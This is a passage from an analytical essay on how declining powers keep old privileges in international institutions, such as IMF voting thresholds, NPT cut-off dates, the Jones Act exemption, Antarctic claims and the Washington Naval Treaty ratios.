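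Global Issues' *UN Charter* (2024) reported an interview in which Palitha Kohona, a former head of the UN Treaty Section, set out the steps that would follow if a political consensus ever emerged. In 2026 the Security Council still has five permanent members and ten elected ones. The Charter still names the Republic of China and the Soviet Union in Article 23 and contains clauses about the "enemy states" of the Second World War.

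The United Kingdom and France come closest to passing the test for entrenchment. They benefit from an identifiable rule, in Articles 23, 27 and 108 of the UN Charter, which gives them more than almost any new allocation of seats would. Both have also lost the empires that helped make them great powers in 1945. They fall short on the fourth condition, which is that they blocked a change another party sought. Both governments support permanent seats for Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, so they have not blocked what the main challengers are asking for.

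London and Paris give up little by offering that support, since it would leave their own seats untouched. A proposal to remove either of them would almost certainly meet a veto, which is probably why no large group of states has pressed for their removal. The test can miss such cases. Russia is in a similar position, as it is much weaker than the Soviet Union was. China and the United States are harder to describe as declining beneficiaries, because China is far stronger than it was in 1945 and the United States is still the leading military power.

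### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Article IX of the NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. The negotiators chose a cutoff for this grandfather clause that had already passed when the treaty opened for signature in July 1968, so no government could qualify by rushing to test a bomb. China qualified because it had first tested one in October 1964. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join the treaty only as a state without nuclear weapons.

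Article VIII makes that date very hard to change. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of all the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party then on the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The same combination of states must then ratify the amendment before it enters into force, and it binds only those that ratify it.

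The Board has 35 members, so close to 30 states without nuclear weapons also have a veto while they serve on it. Germany and Japan are almost always members, and they could veto an amendment that admitted a sixth nuclear-weapon state even if the existing five wanted it. The rule therefore protects the five from demands to disarm, and other parties from a deal among the nuclear powers at their expense.

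The parties had one chance to change the terms without using Article VIII. The treaty entered into force in 1970, and Article X required a conference after 25 years to decide, by simple majority, whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. States without nuclear weapons made up all but five of the parties, so they could have chosen short periods and demanded progress on disarmament before each renewal. In May 1995 the parties agreed without a vote to extend the treaty indefinitely, after more than 100 states had sponsored a resolution in favour of doing so.

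The nuclear-weapon states had lobbied hard for that result and made promises in return. The conference also adopted principles on disarmament, a stronger process for reviewing the treaty and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Fearon's work on commitment gives reason to distrust this kind of bargain, because the states without nuclear weapons gave up their leverage at once, while the other side was to keep its promises later. The states without nuclear weapons can still leave the treaty or refuse to endorse a review conference's conclusions, but they cannot threaten to let the treaty expire.

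The latest NPT review conference showed how little a refusal to endorse achieves. It ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document. The draft would have reaffirmed support for the treaty and for the decisions of the 1995, 2000 and 2010 conferences, which *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) calls a very modest outcome. According to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), the conference's president, Do Hung Viet, brought the parties remarkably close to agreement by presenting a first draft very early. The conference was still the third in a row to fail, which had never happened before.

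The immediate causes of the breakdowns were disputes between particular governments. According to diplomats quoted in Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on language faulting Iran, while Iran rejected that language and objected to the removal of a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, and in 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference. Review conferences work by consensus, so Iran could block agreement just as the United States could. The governments were arguing over a statement about the treaty, and no one had proposed an amendment.

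Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) gives a second reason for the latest failure: the five nuclear-weapon states resisted serious talks about disarmament. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) also criticises their intransigence and notes that the conference produced no new commitments to reduce nuclear dangers. This resistance is better evidence of entrenchment than the quarrel over Iran, because the states that benefit from the rule were opposing something many other parties wanted. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which none of the five has joined.

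Even so, the NPT is a weaker example than it first seems. The rule and its beneficiaries are easy to identify, but the five recognized nuclear-weapon states have not clearly lost power in nuclear arms, the measure that mattered to the original bargain. Russia and the United States still hold most of the world's warheads. The United Kingdom and France have lost economic weight but kept their nuclear weapons, and China has become much stronger in every respect. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have acquired weapons outside the treaty's terms, but few parties want to reward them with recognition.

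The cut-off date therefore looks mainly like a bargain that most parties still want. A Japanese or Brazilian government may resent the privileges of the five and still prefer five nuclear-weapon states to fifteen. Any party can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, yet only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Fear of sanctions may explain some of that restraint. But Bandarra's *No Consensus, Again* (2026) describes the NPT as one of the most widely adhered-to security treaties, and Kimball finds that rhetorical support for it remains strong. Most parties' complaint is that the five have not kept their side of the bargain, which includes a duty under Article VI to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

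### The IMF and the World Bank

An IMF member's quota determines how much the member pays in, how much it can borrow, and most of its votes. The United States began with about a third of the votes, but its share had fallen to 20.75 percent by the mid-1970s. Amending the IMF's Articles of Agreement then required the support of members with 80 percent of the votes, so the United States had just enough to block an amendment by itself.

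The United States' economic position had also weakened. A Senate committee report printed in the White House's *H.R. 13955* (1976) explains that foreigners held more dollars than the United States had gold to redeem, and that President Nixon stopped converting dollars into gold in 1971. Meanwhile, the oil-exporting countries had grown rich. In 1976 IMF members agreed to raise the major oil exporters' share of the votes from 5.49 to 9.90 percent without reducing the collective share of the other developing countries, so the industrial countries' share had to fall.

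According to Gold (1976), *A Report on Certain Recent Legal Developments in the International Monetary Fund*, the United States accepted a cut in its voting share from 20.75 to 19.96 percent "on the understanding" that the majority for amendments would rise from 80 to 85 percent, as would the majority for other decisions that had needed 80 percent. Gold was the IMF's General Counsel but wrote in a personal capacity. The new threshold took effect with the Second Amendment of the Articles in 1978.

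Gold writes that the threshold was raised because, at 80 percent, new members might have diluted the American share until the United States lost its vetoes. He calls the increase "the agreed solution". He assumes there that the United States would keep slightly more than 20 percent. But on his own figure of 19.96 percent, the other members would have held 80.04 percent, and under the old threshold the United States would have lost its veto as soon as the new quotas took effect. Either way, the higher threshold let the United States keep its power to block after giving up votes.

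Gold saw the negotiations from inside and published his account while members were still deciding whether to accept the amendment, so it is good evidence of the amendment's purpose. He does not explain why the other members agreed. One likely reason is that the higher threshold helped them too. Oil exporters, with 9.90 percent of the votes, would have needed allies with slightly more than 10 percent to block an amendment under the 80 percent rule, but only slightly more than 5 percent under the 85 percent rule. Gold points out that any group with more than 15 percent would have the same blocking power as the United States, though only the United States could use it alone.

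The World Bank made the same change a decade later. A resolution of 30 June 1987, printed in the Dutch government's treaty series, Tractatenblad (1987), replaced "four-fifths" with "eighty-five percent" in the Bank's amendment rule. The amendment took effect on 16 February 1989, according to the World Bank's *Articles of Agreement*.

The evidence for the motive is weaker here, because the resolution cites only a recommendation by the Bank's Executive Directors. But the timing is suggestive. In 1986 the Los Angeles Times' *Global Cheapskates* reported that Japan was paying almost 19 percent of the funding for the Bank's arm for the poorest countries and wanted a larger voice in the Bank. Any increase in Japan's share of the votes had to come from other members. In 1992 Congress also authorised American support for raising the amendment threshold at the International Finance Corporation, the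 World Bank's arm for private business, from four fifths to 85 percent, as the U.S. Code records. Three such changes in institutions where the American share was under pressure make a common motive likely.

Since then the United States has kept its vetoes through several rounds of reform. The first recent reform, in 2006, shifted very few votes. Common Dreams (2009) reports that it reduced the American share of IMF votes from 17 to 16.7 percent and raised China's from 2.9 to 3.6 percent, after twelve years of effort by reformers. The combined share of high-income countries fell from 52.7 to 52.3 percent.

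A larger reform followed in 2010 but took effect only in January 2016. Under the IMF's resolution, the new quotas required the consent of members with 70 percent of the existing quotas, which the other members could have supplied without the United States. But the new quotas also had to wait for a separate amendment of the Articles, which needed 85 percent of the votes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Monetary Fund (IMF) Reform*, American law requires Congress to approve any such amendment, so Congress in effect has its own veto.

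The Obama administration supported the reform, but Congress did not approve it until December 2015. China's share then rose from 3.8 to 6.1 percent, while the American share fell from 16.7 to 16.5 percent. So for five years the United States held up a change that most members wanted and that would barely reduce its own share. In December 2023 the IMF's governors approved a further 50 percent increase in quotas, but they distributed it in proportion to existing quotas, which leaves every member's share unchanged.

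The IMF has accepted in principle that votes should follow economic weight. A 2008 report by its Executive Board described realigning quotas with members' "relative weight and role in global economy" as a main aim of reform. It is less clear how to measure that weight. The table compares approximate shares of IMF votes with shares of world output in 2024, measured at market exchange rates and at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries.

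| Country | IMF votes (%) | World output, market rates (%) | World output, purchasing power parity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.5 | 26 | 15 |
| China | 6.1 | 17 | 19 |
| Japan | 6.1 | 4 | 3 |
| Germany | 5.3 | 4 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 4.0 | 3 | 2 |
| France | 4.0 | 3 | 2 |
| India | 2.6 | 4 | 8 |

China has far fewer IMF votes than its output would justify, whether output is measured at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity. Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and France have more than theirs would justify on both measures. The United States has too few votes at market exchange rates and slightly too many at purchasing power parity. Its privilege therefore comes less from its number of votes than from a threshold that gives it a veto with 16.5 percent of them. The IMF's quota formula combines the two measures of output with trade, financial reserves and exposure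 to economic shocks. Members have argued for years over how much each should count, because every choice shifts votes between them.

The World Bank shows a similar pattern. The political economists Vestergaard and Wade note that members have repeatedly endorsed the principle that votes should reflect economic weight, though it is not in the Bank's Articles. They also describe American resistance to a larger Chinese vote. In 2018, members agreed on a reform that would give China 5.71 percent of the votes, when it produced 18.7 percent of world output at purchasing power parity, according to the Congressional Research Service. The American share would fall from 15.98 to 15.87 percent.

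The Congressional Research Service's *The World Bank* (2024) reports that the United States' share of votes at the Bank had fallen to 15.49 percent by May 2024. If other members bought enough new shares to raise total votes by about 3.3 percent, and the United States bought none, its share would fall to 15 percent and it would lose its veto. Vestergaard and Wade explain that this is unlikely to happen against its will, because shareholders have a pre-emptive right to buy part of any new issue and can use it to protect themselves from dilution. That right also helps small European shareholders, whose votes China would need to catch up.

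Of the three cases, the IMF comes closest to meeting the whole test. The rule is the 85 percent threshold, and the United States is the only member with enough votes to block a decision alone. The United States was much stronger in 1944, when it first obtained a veto, than in 1976, when it negotiated a new threshold to keep that veto. Others have also tried to change the rule. In 2009 a committee led by Trevor Manuel, then South Africa's finance minister, recommended lowering the threshold to between 70 and 75 percent, which would have ended the American veto. Members did not adopt the proposal, and could not have done so without American consent, because lowering the threshold would have required 85 percent of the votes.

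The evidence on the fourth condition is still incomplete because the Manuel proposal never reached a formal vote that the United States could block. The clearest obstruction on record is the five-year delay to the 2010 reform, which ended when Congress gave way. In the 1970s the other members got the larger share they had asked for on behalf of the oil exporters, and the United States blocked only the loss of its own veto that would otherwise have followed.

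Realists can also point out that the United States had bargaining power beyond its votes. According to the IMF's official history, the Fund came close to halting new loans in 1983 while Congress delayed an increase in quotas. It had never before faced having to refuse loans for lack of money. A member whose contribution matters that much would have influence under any voting rule. But the United States has to exercise that influence case by case, often with some political damage to itself, whereas the 85 percent rule lets it stop an amendment simply by not accepting it.

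China has since obtained a similar rule at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it founded and which opened in January 2016, the same month the delayed IMF reform took effect. The bank's most important decisions, including most charter amendments, need three quarters of the votes, and China holds about 26 percent. Its margin over the blocking share is about as thin as the American one was in 1976. If new members dilute China's share to a quarter, it will have to accept losing its veto or ask the other members to raise the threshold.

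## What have savings clauses protected, and for whom?

A state with a veto must keep enough votes to use it, as the United States has done at the IMF. A savings clause avoids this requirement because the exemption continues without a vote. Governments have written such clauses to protect shipping laws, farm subsidies, polar territory and freedom of action against old enemies. Some still benefit their holders considerably, while others never had much effect.

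### Trade laws older than the treaty

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947 governed most trade in goods until the World Trade Organization (WTO) took over in 1995. Part II of the agreement banned most import quotas and forbade governments to treat foreign goods worse than domestic ones. The founders put the agreement into effect through a protocol that committed them to apply Part II only "to the fullest extent not inconsistent with existing legislation", so a government could keep an older law that broke the rules.

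According to the WTO's *Provisional Application of the General Agreement*, the drafters thought the charter of a new International Trade Organization would soon supersede the GATT, and they did not want to delay the tariff cuts while parliaments rewrote their laws. The charter never came into force, so the temporary arrangement lasted nearly half a century.

The clause protected later members as well as founders. Founders could exempt laws in force on 30 October 1947, while states that joined later could usually exempt laws existing on the date of their own accession protocol. A working party in 1949 feared that the 1947 date would put new members off. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, has a single cut-off date for everyone.

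GATT members also read the clause narrowly, applying it from 1949 only to laws that left officials no choice. So Brazil could keep discriminatory taxes that only its Congress could change. Norway lost a case over apples and pears in 1989 because its 1934 law allowed, but did not require, the king to ban imports. Thailand lost a case over cigarettes the next year for much the same reason. By then, dispute panels also expected the government relying on the clause to prove that it applied.

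The most important ruling concerned an American law of 1891 that protected domestic printers. In 1976 Congress set the law to expire on 1 July 1982, but in July 1982 it postponed the expiry. The European Communities complained. The United States could argue that the law was no more restrictive than it had been in 1947, but a panel decided in 1984 that the clause was a "one-way street". Once a government had brought a law closer to the GATT's rules, it could not reverse the change, even if the law would be no more restrictive than in 1947.

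Every voluntary reform therefore reduced what a government could exempt. By 1994 few of the old laws remained in force, according to *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, a 1998 guide by the WTO secretariat. The guide names one that did, the Jones Act.

### The Jones Act exemption

The Jones Act of 1920 reserves shipping between American ports for vessels that are built, registered and mostly crewed in the United States. Its exemption from GATT rules should have ended when the WTO replaced the GATT of 1947, because the new agreements left out the protocol that had provided it. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry reports that other members wanted to end the exemption but the United States insisted on keeping it.

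The result was paragraph 3 of the WTO's *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade 1994*, which does not mention the United States or the Jones Act. It exempts laws that bar foreign-built vessels from commercial use between points in a country's own waters, if the country enacted them before it joined the GATT and notified them before the WTO was established. The United States gave notice on 20 December 1994, twelve days before the deadline, and no other country can now qualify.

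The exemption covers the "continuation or prompt renewal" of such a law, wording that would have helped the United States in the printing case. It also covers amendments, but the law loses its protection if an amendment makes it less compatible with the trade rules. The other members also obtained a review after five years and then every two years, annual statistics on ship deliveries, and a right to impose proportionate limits on American-built ships.

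The review is meant to examine whether the conditions that created the need for the exemption "still prevail". The paragraph does not specify those conditions, or what happens if they no longer exist. In its submission to the WTO's *Five-Year Review of the Exemption Provided Under Paragraph 3 of the GATT* (1999), the United States said the conditions still existed. It argued that the Navy needed a shipbuilding industry, and that commercial orders for domestic routes helped keep shipyards open when military orders fell.

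The review did not get far enough for other members to test that argument. In the WTO's *Preparations for the 1999 Ministerial Conference* (1999), the European Communities, Japan, Hong Kong, the Dominican Republic and Guatemala asked for an in-depth review by the end of 2000. They reported that after three meetings, members still had not agreed whether a review should analyse the notified law in full and compare conditions in 1994 with those in 1999. Nobody had assessed the law when the United States notified it, either.

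Lloyd's List's *US faces grilling over Jones Act exemption* (2007) describes a similar argument eight years later. Norway complained that the exemption made it essentially impossible to sell ships to the United States. Japan objected that the Americans had no numerical test of how much shipbuilding capacity national security required, and feared that the exemption "would be permitted forever". The American delegation replied that the judgement was qualitative, and that the law remained exempt as long as Congress had not made it less compatible with the rules.

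The right to retaliate is of little use to the other members, because American yards build well under 1 percent of the world's commercial tonnage and limits on American-built ships would hurt almost nobody. The condition on amendments seems to have had more effect. Joshi reports in *WTO review fears derail proposed Jones Act amendment* that Congressman Gene Taylor proposed to bar ships converted or repaired in foreign yards from domestic routes. Fear of losing the WTO exemption apparently sidelined his proposal.

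The Jones Act case meets the test for entrenchment quite well. The rule is identifiable and has one beneficiary, the United States, whose shipyards led the world during the Second World War and now barely compete internationally. Other members have pressed for change, and the United States has relied on the exemption to resist them. However, the 1947 clause was not enough by itself to preserve the advantage past 1995. The United States had to bargain for a new exemption while it was still the largest economy in the negotiations, and the text alone has been enough only since 1995.

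The exemption has also preserved a legal right better than it has preserved the industry. The Congressional Research Service's *Shipping Under the Jones Act* reports that defence officials credit the law with maintaining a baseline of shipyard capability but think the shrinking fleet calls for a reassessment. The law can also inconvenience Americans. According to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration temporarily waives Jones Act shipping restrictions* (2026), the administration waived the law for 60 days in March 2026, as oil and gas prices rose, and later extended the waiver to 16 August. A waiver should not endanger the exemption, because it leaves the law unchanged.

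### Farm subsidies and the ceilings of 1995

The WTO's Agreement on Agriculture instead turned past subsidies into future entitlements. Governments calculated how much they had spent in 1986–88 on the kinds of support that distort trade most, such as guaranteed prices. Developed countries that had spent more than a small minimum then had to cut the total by 20 percent by 2000. The remaining amount became their permanent annual ceiling.

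Countries that had reported little or no such support received no ceiling of this kind. They could spend only a minimal amount, known as *de minimis* support, set as a percentage of the value of each product. A second allowance covers support not tied to a particular product and is set at the same percentage of total farm output. China joined in 2001 and accepted a percentage between the rates for developed and developing countries.

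| Member | Annual ceiling for support above the minimum | Minimum, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | About €72 billion before the United Kingdom left | 5% |
| United States | $19.1 billion | 5% |
| China | None | 8.5% |
| India | None | 10% |

Suppose each of the four grows a crop worth $10 billion. China may support it with up to $850 million a year and India with up to $1 billion. The United States may spend only $500 million under its minimum, but if it spends more, the whole amount counts towards its ceiling. It could spend $10 billion on that crop and still have $9.1 billion for others. The EU has even more room. A competitor might have grounds to complain under other WTO rules on subsidies, but not under the agriculture ceilings.

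The difference has affected India most clearly in rice. India buys rice from farmers at a guaranteed price, and the agreement measures the subsidy against a fixed world price from 1986–88, so inflation raises the measured subsidy even if farmers are no better off. For 2018–19, India reported support of $5 billion on a crop worth $43.7 billion, or about 11.5 percent, which was above its limit. It avoided a legal challenge by using a temporary arrangement for public food stocks that WTO members agreed to in 2013. China lost a case in 2019 because its support for wheat and rice had exceeded its limit of 8.5 percent.

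Yet the old subsidisers' advantage has shrunk, because their ceilings are fixed sums of money, while the minimum allowances are percentages of farm output. American farm sales were about $190 billion in 2000, so a ceiling of $19.1 billion equalled 10 percent of sales. Sales have since risen above $500 billion, and the same ceiling is now less than 4 percent. China's farm output is now worth more than $1.5 trillion, so its allowance for general support alone is over $127 billion. The EU and the United States can still concentrate a large subsidy on a few products, which China cannot do.

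In July 2017 China and India proposed abolishing support above the minimum. They calculated that developed countries held more than 90 percent of the entitlements, worth nearly $160 billion. The WTO decides by consensus, so the EU and the United States could block the proposal without outvoting its supporters. A 2008 draft would have cut the EU's ceiling by 70 percent and the US ceiling by 60 percent. That draft failed for several reasons, including a dispute over how far India and other developing countries could raise tariffs when food imports surged, so the main beneficiaries of the ceilings were not solely to blame.

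The EU needs its entitlement less than it used to. It has moved most of its farm support into payments that do not depend on current production, which do not count toward the ceiling, and it now uses roughly a tenth of what it is allowed. It still has reason to keep the unused part, as insurance and as something to bargain with. The United States has used more of its ceiling, especially after 2018, when it compensated farmers for losses in its trade war with China.

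Both sides complain of privileges left over from an earlier balance of economic power. In a paper on WTO reform, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2025) called it untenable for the rules "to apply to some Members, and not others, in perpetuity". It was objecting to the special terms for developing countries, which it thinks significant trading powers should no longer receive. Japan could have made the same objection to the US exemption from WTO rules for the Jones Act.

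### Frozen claims in Antarctica

By the 1950s, seven states claimed parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. The Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlapped, and in 1952 Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British party at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims but reserved the right to make their own.

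Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 preserved all these positions. A state that signed the treaty did not give up any claim or basis for one, and it could still refuse to recognise the claims of others. Nothing a state does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim. The treaty also prohibits new claims and the enlargement of existing ones.

This helps claimants because a claim to territory can otherwise weaken with time. International courts look at which state has exercised authority in a disputed area and whether its rivals objected. Australia claims about 42 percent of Antarctica and occupies very little of it. Without Article IV, it would have to police that area or let other states build up a record of activity there. Under the treaty, it can keep the claim with almost no effort or expense.

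The clause also helps non-claimants, because they can use the land without accepting anyone's title to it. The United States has run a station at the South Pole, where most of the claims meet, since before the treaty, and it asks no claimant for permission. It can tolerate the claims, and claimants can tolerate such stations, because neither side's silence counts as consent.

States that arrived later get less from the Antarctic Treaty. China has five stations in Antarctica, three of them in the area that Australia claims. The stations give China scientific data, experience and influence, but no basis for sovereignty. While the treaty lasts, neither China's stations nor Australia's neglect of most of its claim can change the legal position. If the treaty collapsed, the states already in Antarctica would be best placed to take control, regardless of the legal status of their past activities.

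Article IX of the Antarctic Treaty also gives the twelve states that negotiated it a permanent place in its decision-making meetings. These are the seven claimants plus Belgium, Japan, South Africa, the Soviet Union (now Russia) and the United States. A state that joins later has this consultative status only while it demonstrates its interest through "substantial scientific research activity". Belgium kept its seat despite having no Antarctic base from the 1960s until 2009, whereas a later member without a base for that long could have lost its place.

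The privilege matters less because the founders admitted the states most able to challenge the treaty. In the early 1980s Malaysia began a campaign at the United Nations to replace the treaty with a regime that treated Antarctica as the common heritage of mankind. The consultative parties refused to negotiate on that basis, but they gave consultative status to Brazil and India in 1983 and China in 1985, which gave those states a stake in the system Malaysia was attacking. Malaysia joined the treaty in 2011.

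The Antarctic Treaty now has 29 consultative parties, 17 of which gained that status after the original twelve. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision, including whether to admit another. In 2024 they could not agree to admit either Belarus or Canada. The founders' remaining privilege is that they don't have to keep qualifying for consultative status.

Article IV fits the test for entrenchment less well than the Jones Act exemption does. The United Kingdom is weaker than it was in 1959 and still has its claim, but the clause never awarded it the territory. When Malaysia sought a change, both claimants and non-claimants resisted, including the superpowers. Since 1991 any consultative party could have called a conference to review the treaty, but none has. Article IV therefore looks more like a bargain most of the parties want than a way for one declining state to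 hold back the rest.

### The Monroe Doctrine

The United States obtained the best-known savings clause of the interwar period, in a treaty it never joined. In 1823 President Monroe had warned European powers against further colonisation or interference in the Americas. By 1919 American senators feared that the League of Nations would give outsiders a say in the region. President Wilson returned to the peace conference and secured Article 21 of the League Covenant, which said that nothing in the Covenant would affect the validity of "regional understandings like the Monroe doctrine".

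Few people were satisfied with Article 21's description of the Monroe Doctrine as a regional understanding. The term implied that Latin American governments had agreed to the doctrine, but the United States had announced it by itself. In 1928 Costa Rica asked the League what the doctrine meant. The League's Council declined to define it and replied that Article 21 did not give such engagements any validity they had previously lacked. When Mexico joined the League in 1931, it stated that it had never accepted the understanding mentioned in Article 21.

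The Senate rejected the treaty anyway, so the Covenant never bound the state the clause was meant to protect. The United States kept intervening in Central America and the Caribbean in the 1920s because it had the ships and marines, and European governments had little wish to oppose it there. When Colombia and Peru fought over the town of Leticia in 1932–33, the League helped to settle the dispute and administered the town for a year. Washington approved, and Article 21 did not prevent the League from acting. This case fits the realists' account well, since American power was growing throughout the period and the doctrine would probably have survived without the clause.

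### The enemy-state clauses

The UN Charter contains a savings clause for the winners of the Second World War. Article 107 provides that nothing in the Charter shall "invalidate or preclude action" that the responsible governments take or authorise against a wartime enemy as a result of the war. Article 53 requires regional organisations to get the Security Council's approval before they use force, but exempts measures against a former enemy under arrangements "directed against renewal of aggressive policy" by that state.

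In 1945 these two articles allowed the Allies to occupy Germany and Japan and impose peace terms without the UN's permission. They soon lost that purpose, and the former enemies had all become UN members by 1973. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union nevertheless cited both articles to claim a right to intervene in West Germany. The three Western allies rejected the claim.

In 1995 the General Assembly voted 155 to 0, with three abstentions, to begin the process of removing the clauses, which it described as obsolete. World leaders resolved again to delete them in 2005. Neither decision amended the Charter, though no permanent member has vetoed the deletion. Governments have probably seen little point in asking well over a hundred parliaments to ratify a change that seemed symbolic, and many wanted to avoid amending the Charter until they could agree on a larger Security Council.

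In November 2025, China's embassy in Tokyo revived the enemy-state clauses as an argument, after Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could create a situation in which Japan might use force. The embassy claimed on X that if Japan again moved towards a policy of aggression, China and other founding members could take direct military action without the Security Council's authorisation. Japan's foreign ministry replied that the clauses were obsolete and that China itself had voted for the 1995 resolution.

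Reports that China "invoked" the clauses are accurate only in the sense that its embassy cited them in a public dispute. China took no military action under them. The legal claim is also weak, because Japan has been a UN member since 1956, with the same protection against the use of force as any other member, and a threat over Taiwan in 2025 would be hard to describe as action resulting from a war that ended in 1945. China's best reply is that a General Assembly resolution cannot repeal an article of the Charter.

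The clauses show how long a neglected exemption can remain available. They survived without anyone having to defend them, and China eventually cited them even though it had voted to remove them. China is much stronger than it was in 1945, so this is not a case of a declining power keeping an old privilege.

### What a veto can do that a savings clause cannot

A state that uses a veto has to refuse something, and others can see it refusing, as they did when Congress held up the 2010 IMF reform. To keep the Jones Act exemption, the United States only has to file its statistics, leave the law unchanged and attend the reviews, while its critics need a consensus that includes the United States. Australia can do even less, because inaction does not weaken its claim.

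However, a savings clause covers only what the parties listed or what already existed, whereas a veto can also protect interests that its holder acquired after the treaty began. The United States cannot extend its shipping exemption to aircraft, and Congress cannot tighten the Jones Act without risking the exemption. India cannot claim a higher subsidy ceiling just because it now has more to spend, and Norway cannot enlarge its Antarctic claim. A savings clause can also end with its treaty. When the WTO replaced the old GATT, governments that still had exempt laws lost their protection unless they could negotiate a new exemption, and only the United States secured one, for its ships.

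## What happened to arms treaties built on a measured balance of forces?

Negotiators could exempt the Jones Act or freeze Australia's claim in Antarctica without measuring anyone's strength, but a treaty that limits armed forces usually depends on a count of what each side has. Governments counted battleship tonnage in 1922, soldiers in the 1970s and tanks in 1990. They disagreed about the figures each time, and each unit left out something that later mattered.

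### The naval ratio

By 1921 the United States and Japan were both building large battle fleets. Britain, which the First World War had left nearly bankrupt, could no longer be sure of outbuilding them. Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, invited the main naval powers to Washington and opened the conference by naming the ships he wanted them to scrap. Five powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. It capped the total tonnage of each state's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and, separately, of its aircraft carriers. The table uses the treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) and gives all figures in thousands of tons.

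| State | Capital-ship ceiling | Carrier ceiling | Capital ships kept at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525 | 135 | 501 |
| British Empire | 525 | 135 | 580 |
| Japan | 315 | 81 | 301 |
| France | 175 | 60 | 218 |
| Italy | 175 | 60 | 180 |

Historians usually quote the capital-ship ratio as 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, although the French and Italian tonnages work out to 1.67. The ceilings applied to replacement ships, so the fleets would match them only after the older ships had been replaced. At the start, the British fleet was 16 percent larger than the American one.

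Hughes said his ratio reflected existing strength, but that strength depended on which ships were counted. The Japanese delegation at first insisted that the true ratio of Britain, the United States and Japan was 147:100:70.5, according to 1914-1918-online. The American count gave credit for ships still under construction, of which the United States had many.

The ratio also predated the count of existing ships. *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* describes an earlier plan in which the US Navy's senior advisers proposed ceilings of 1,000,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 600,000 for Japan. They had started from the fleet they thought the United States needed. The count probably helped to justify a ratio that American planners already favoured.

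Japan's navy wanted 70 percent of American strength because its planners assumed that an attacking fleet crossing the Pacific would need about one and a half times the defender's strength. With Japan at 70 percent, the American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's, just short of that margin, but with Japan at 60 percent it would be 1.67 times as large and could expect to win.

Japan accepted 60 percent in return for Article XIX, which barred the United States, Britain and Japan from building new bases or fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. Without a fortified base in Guam or the Philippines, an American fleet would arrive weaker, so a 60 percent fleet would be worth more to Japan. The historian Roger Dingman, writing for the US Naval Institute, adds that American codebreakers were reading Japanese cables, which confirmed press reports of Tokyo's minimum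 terms. Japan therefore could not hide those terms, as a bargaining government normally can.

### What a ton left out

The treaty measured ships by displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside, which equals the ship's weight. That weight depends on what is on board, so the negotiators defined "standard displacement" as the displacement of a ship with its full crew, ammunition, food and equipment for war, but without fuel or spare water for the boilers.

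Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), a post on a naval history blog, explains that the Americans objected to counting fuel towards a ship's tonnage because their ships had to cross the Pacific. If a treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons including fuel, an American cruiser that needed 2,500 tons of fuel would have 7,500 tons left for its hull, engines, armour and guns. An Italian cruiser that stayed in the Mediterranean and needed only 1,000 tons of fuel would have 9,000. If fuel didn't count, both would have 10,000. The American ship would still need a bigger hull to hold its fuel, so excluding fuel only partly removed the disadvantage.

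Even this careful definition left room for doubt. Ships already in service kept the tonnage their own navies had assigned under national rules. In January 1931 a member of the British parliament asked how other navies applied the definition to new ships. The Admiralty replied (Hansard, 1931) that it allowed 320 pounds for each sailor and his belongings, but did not know what weight other navies allowed, how much ammunition they counted, or how many weeks of food.

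These gaps were small. On a battleship with a crew of 1,000, halving the allowance for each sailor would change the total by about 70 tons out of 35,000. Deliberate cheating mattered more. Naval Gazing says that Japan cheated extensively and that its *Mogami*-class cruisers were probably the worst violators of the tonnage limit. It guesses that a navy could exceed the limit by perhaps 30 percent before the other powers noticed. The United States also stretched the rules by listing two carriers at 33,000 tons when they displaced 36,000, and claiming the difference under an allowance for protecting existing ships against air and submarine attack.

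States made the treaty's largest omissions openly. The treaty limited individual cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number, and it did not limit submarines at all. After Britain failed to get submarines banned, its delegation said it could not accept a limit on the number of cruisers while submarines existed, according to a 1922 official report held by the National Library of New Zealand. Britain also wanted about 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan wanted it to have. Navies then competed in building cruisers, and many of the new ships had exactly the maximum tonnage and gun size.

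The treaty did not limit aircraft either, only the ships that carried them. It let Britain keep the 26,500-ton battlecruiser *Repulse*. In December 1941, land-based Japanese bombers sank *Repulse* and a new battleship off Malaya, and Japan lost only a few planes.

### The ratios of 1930

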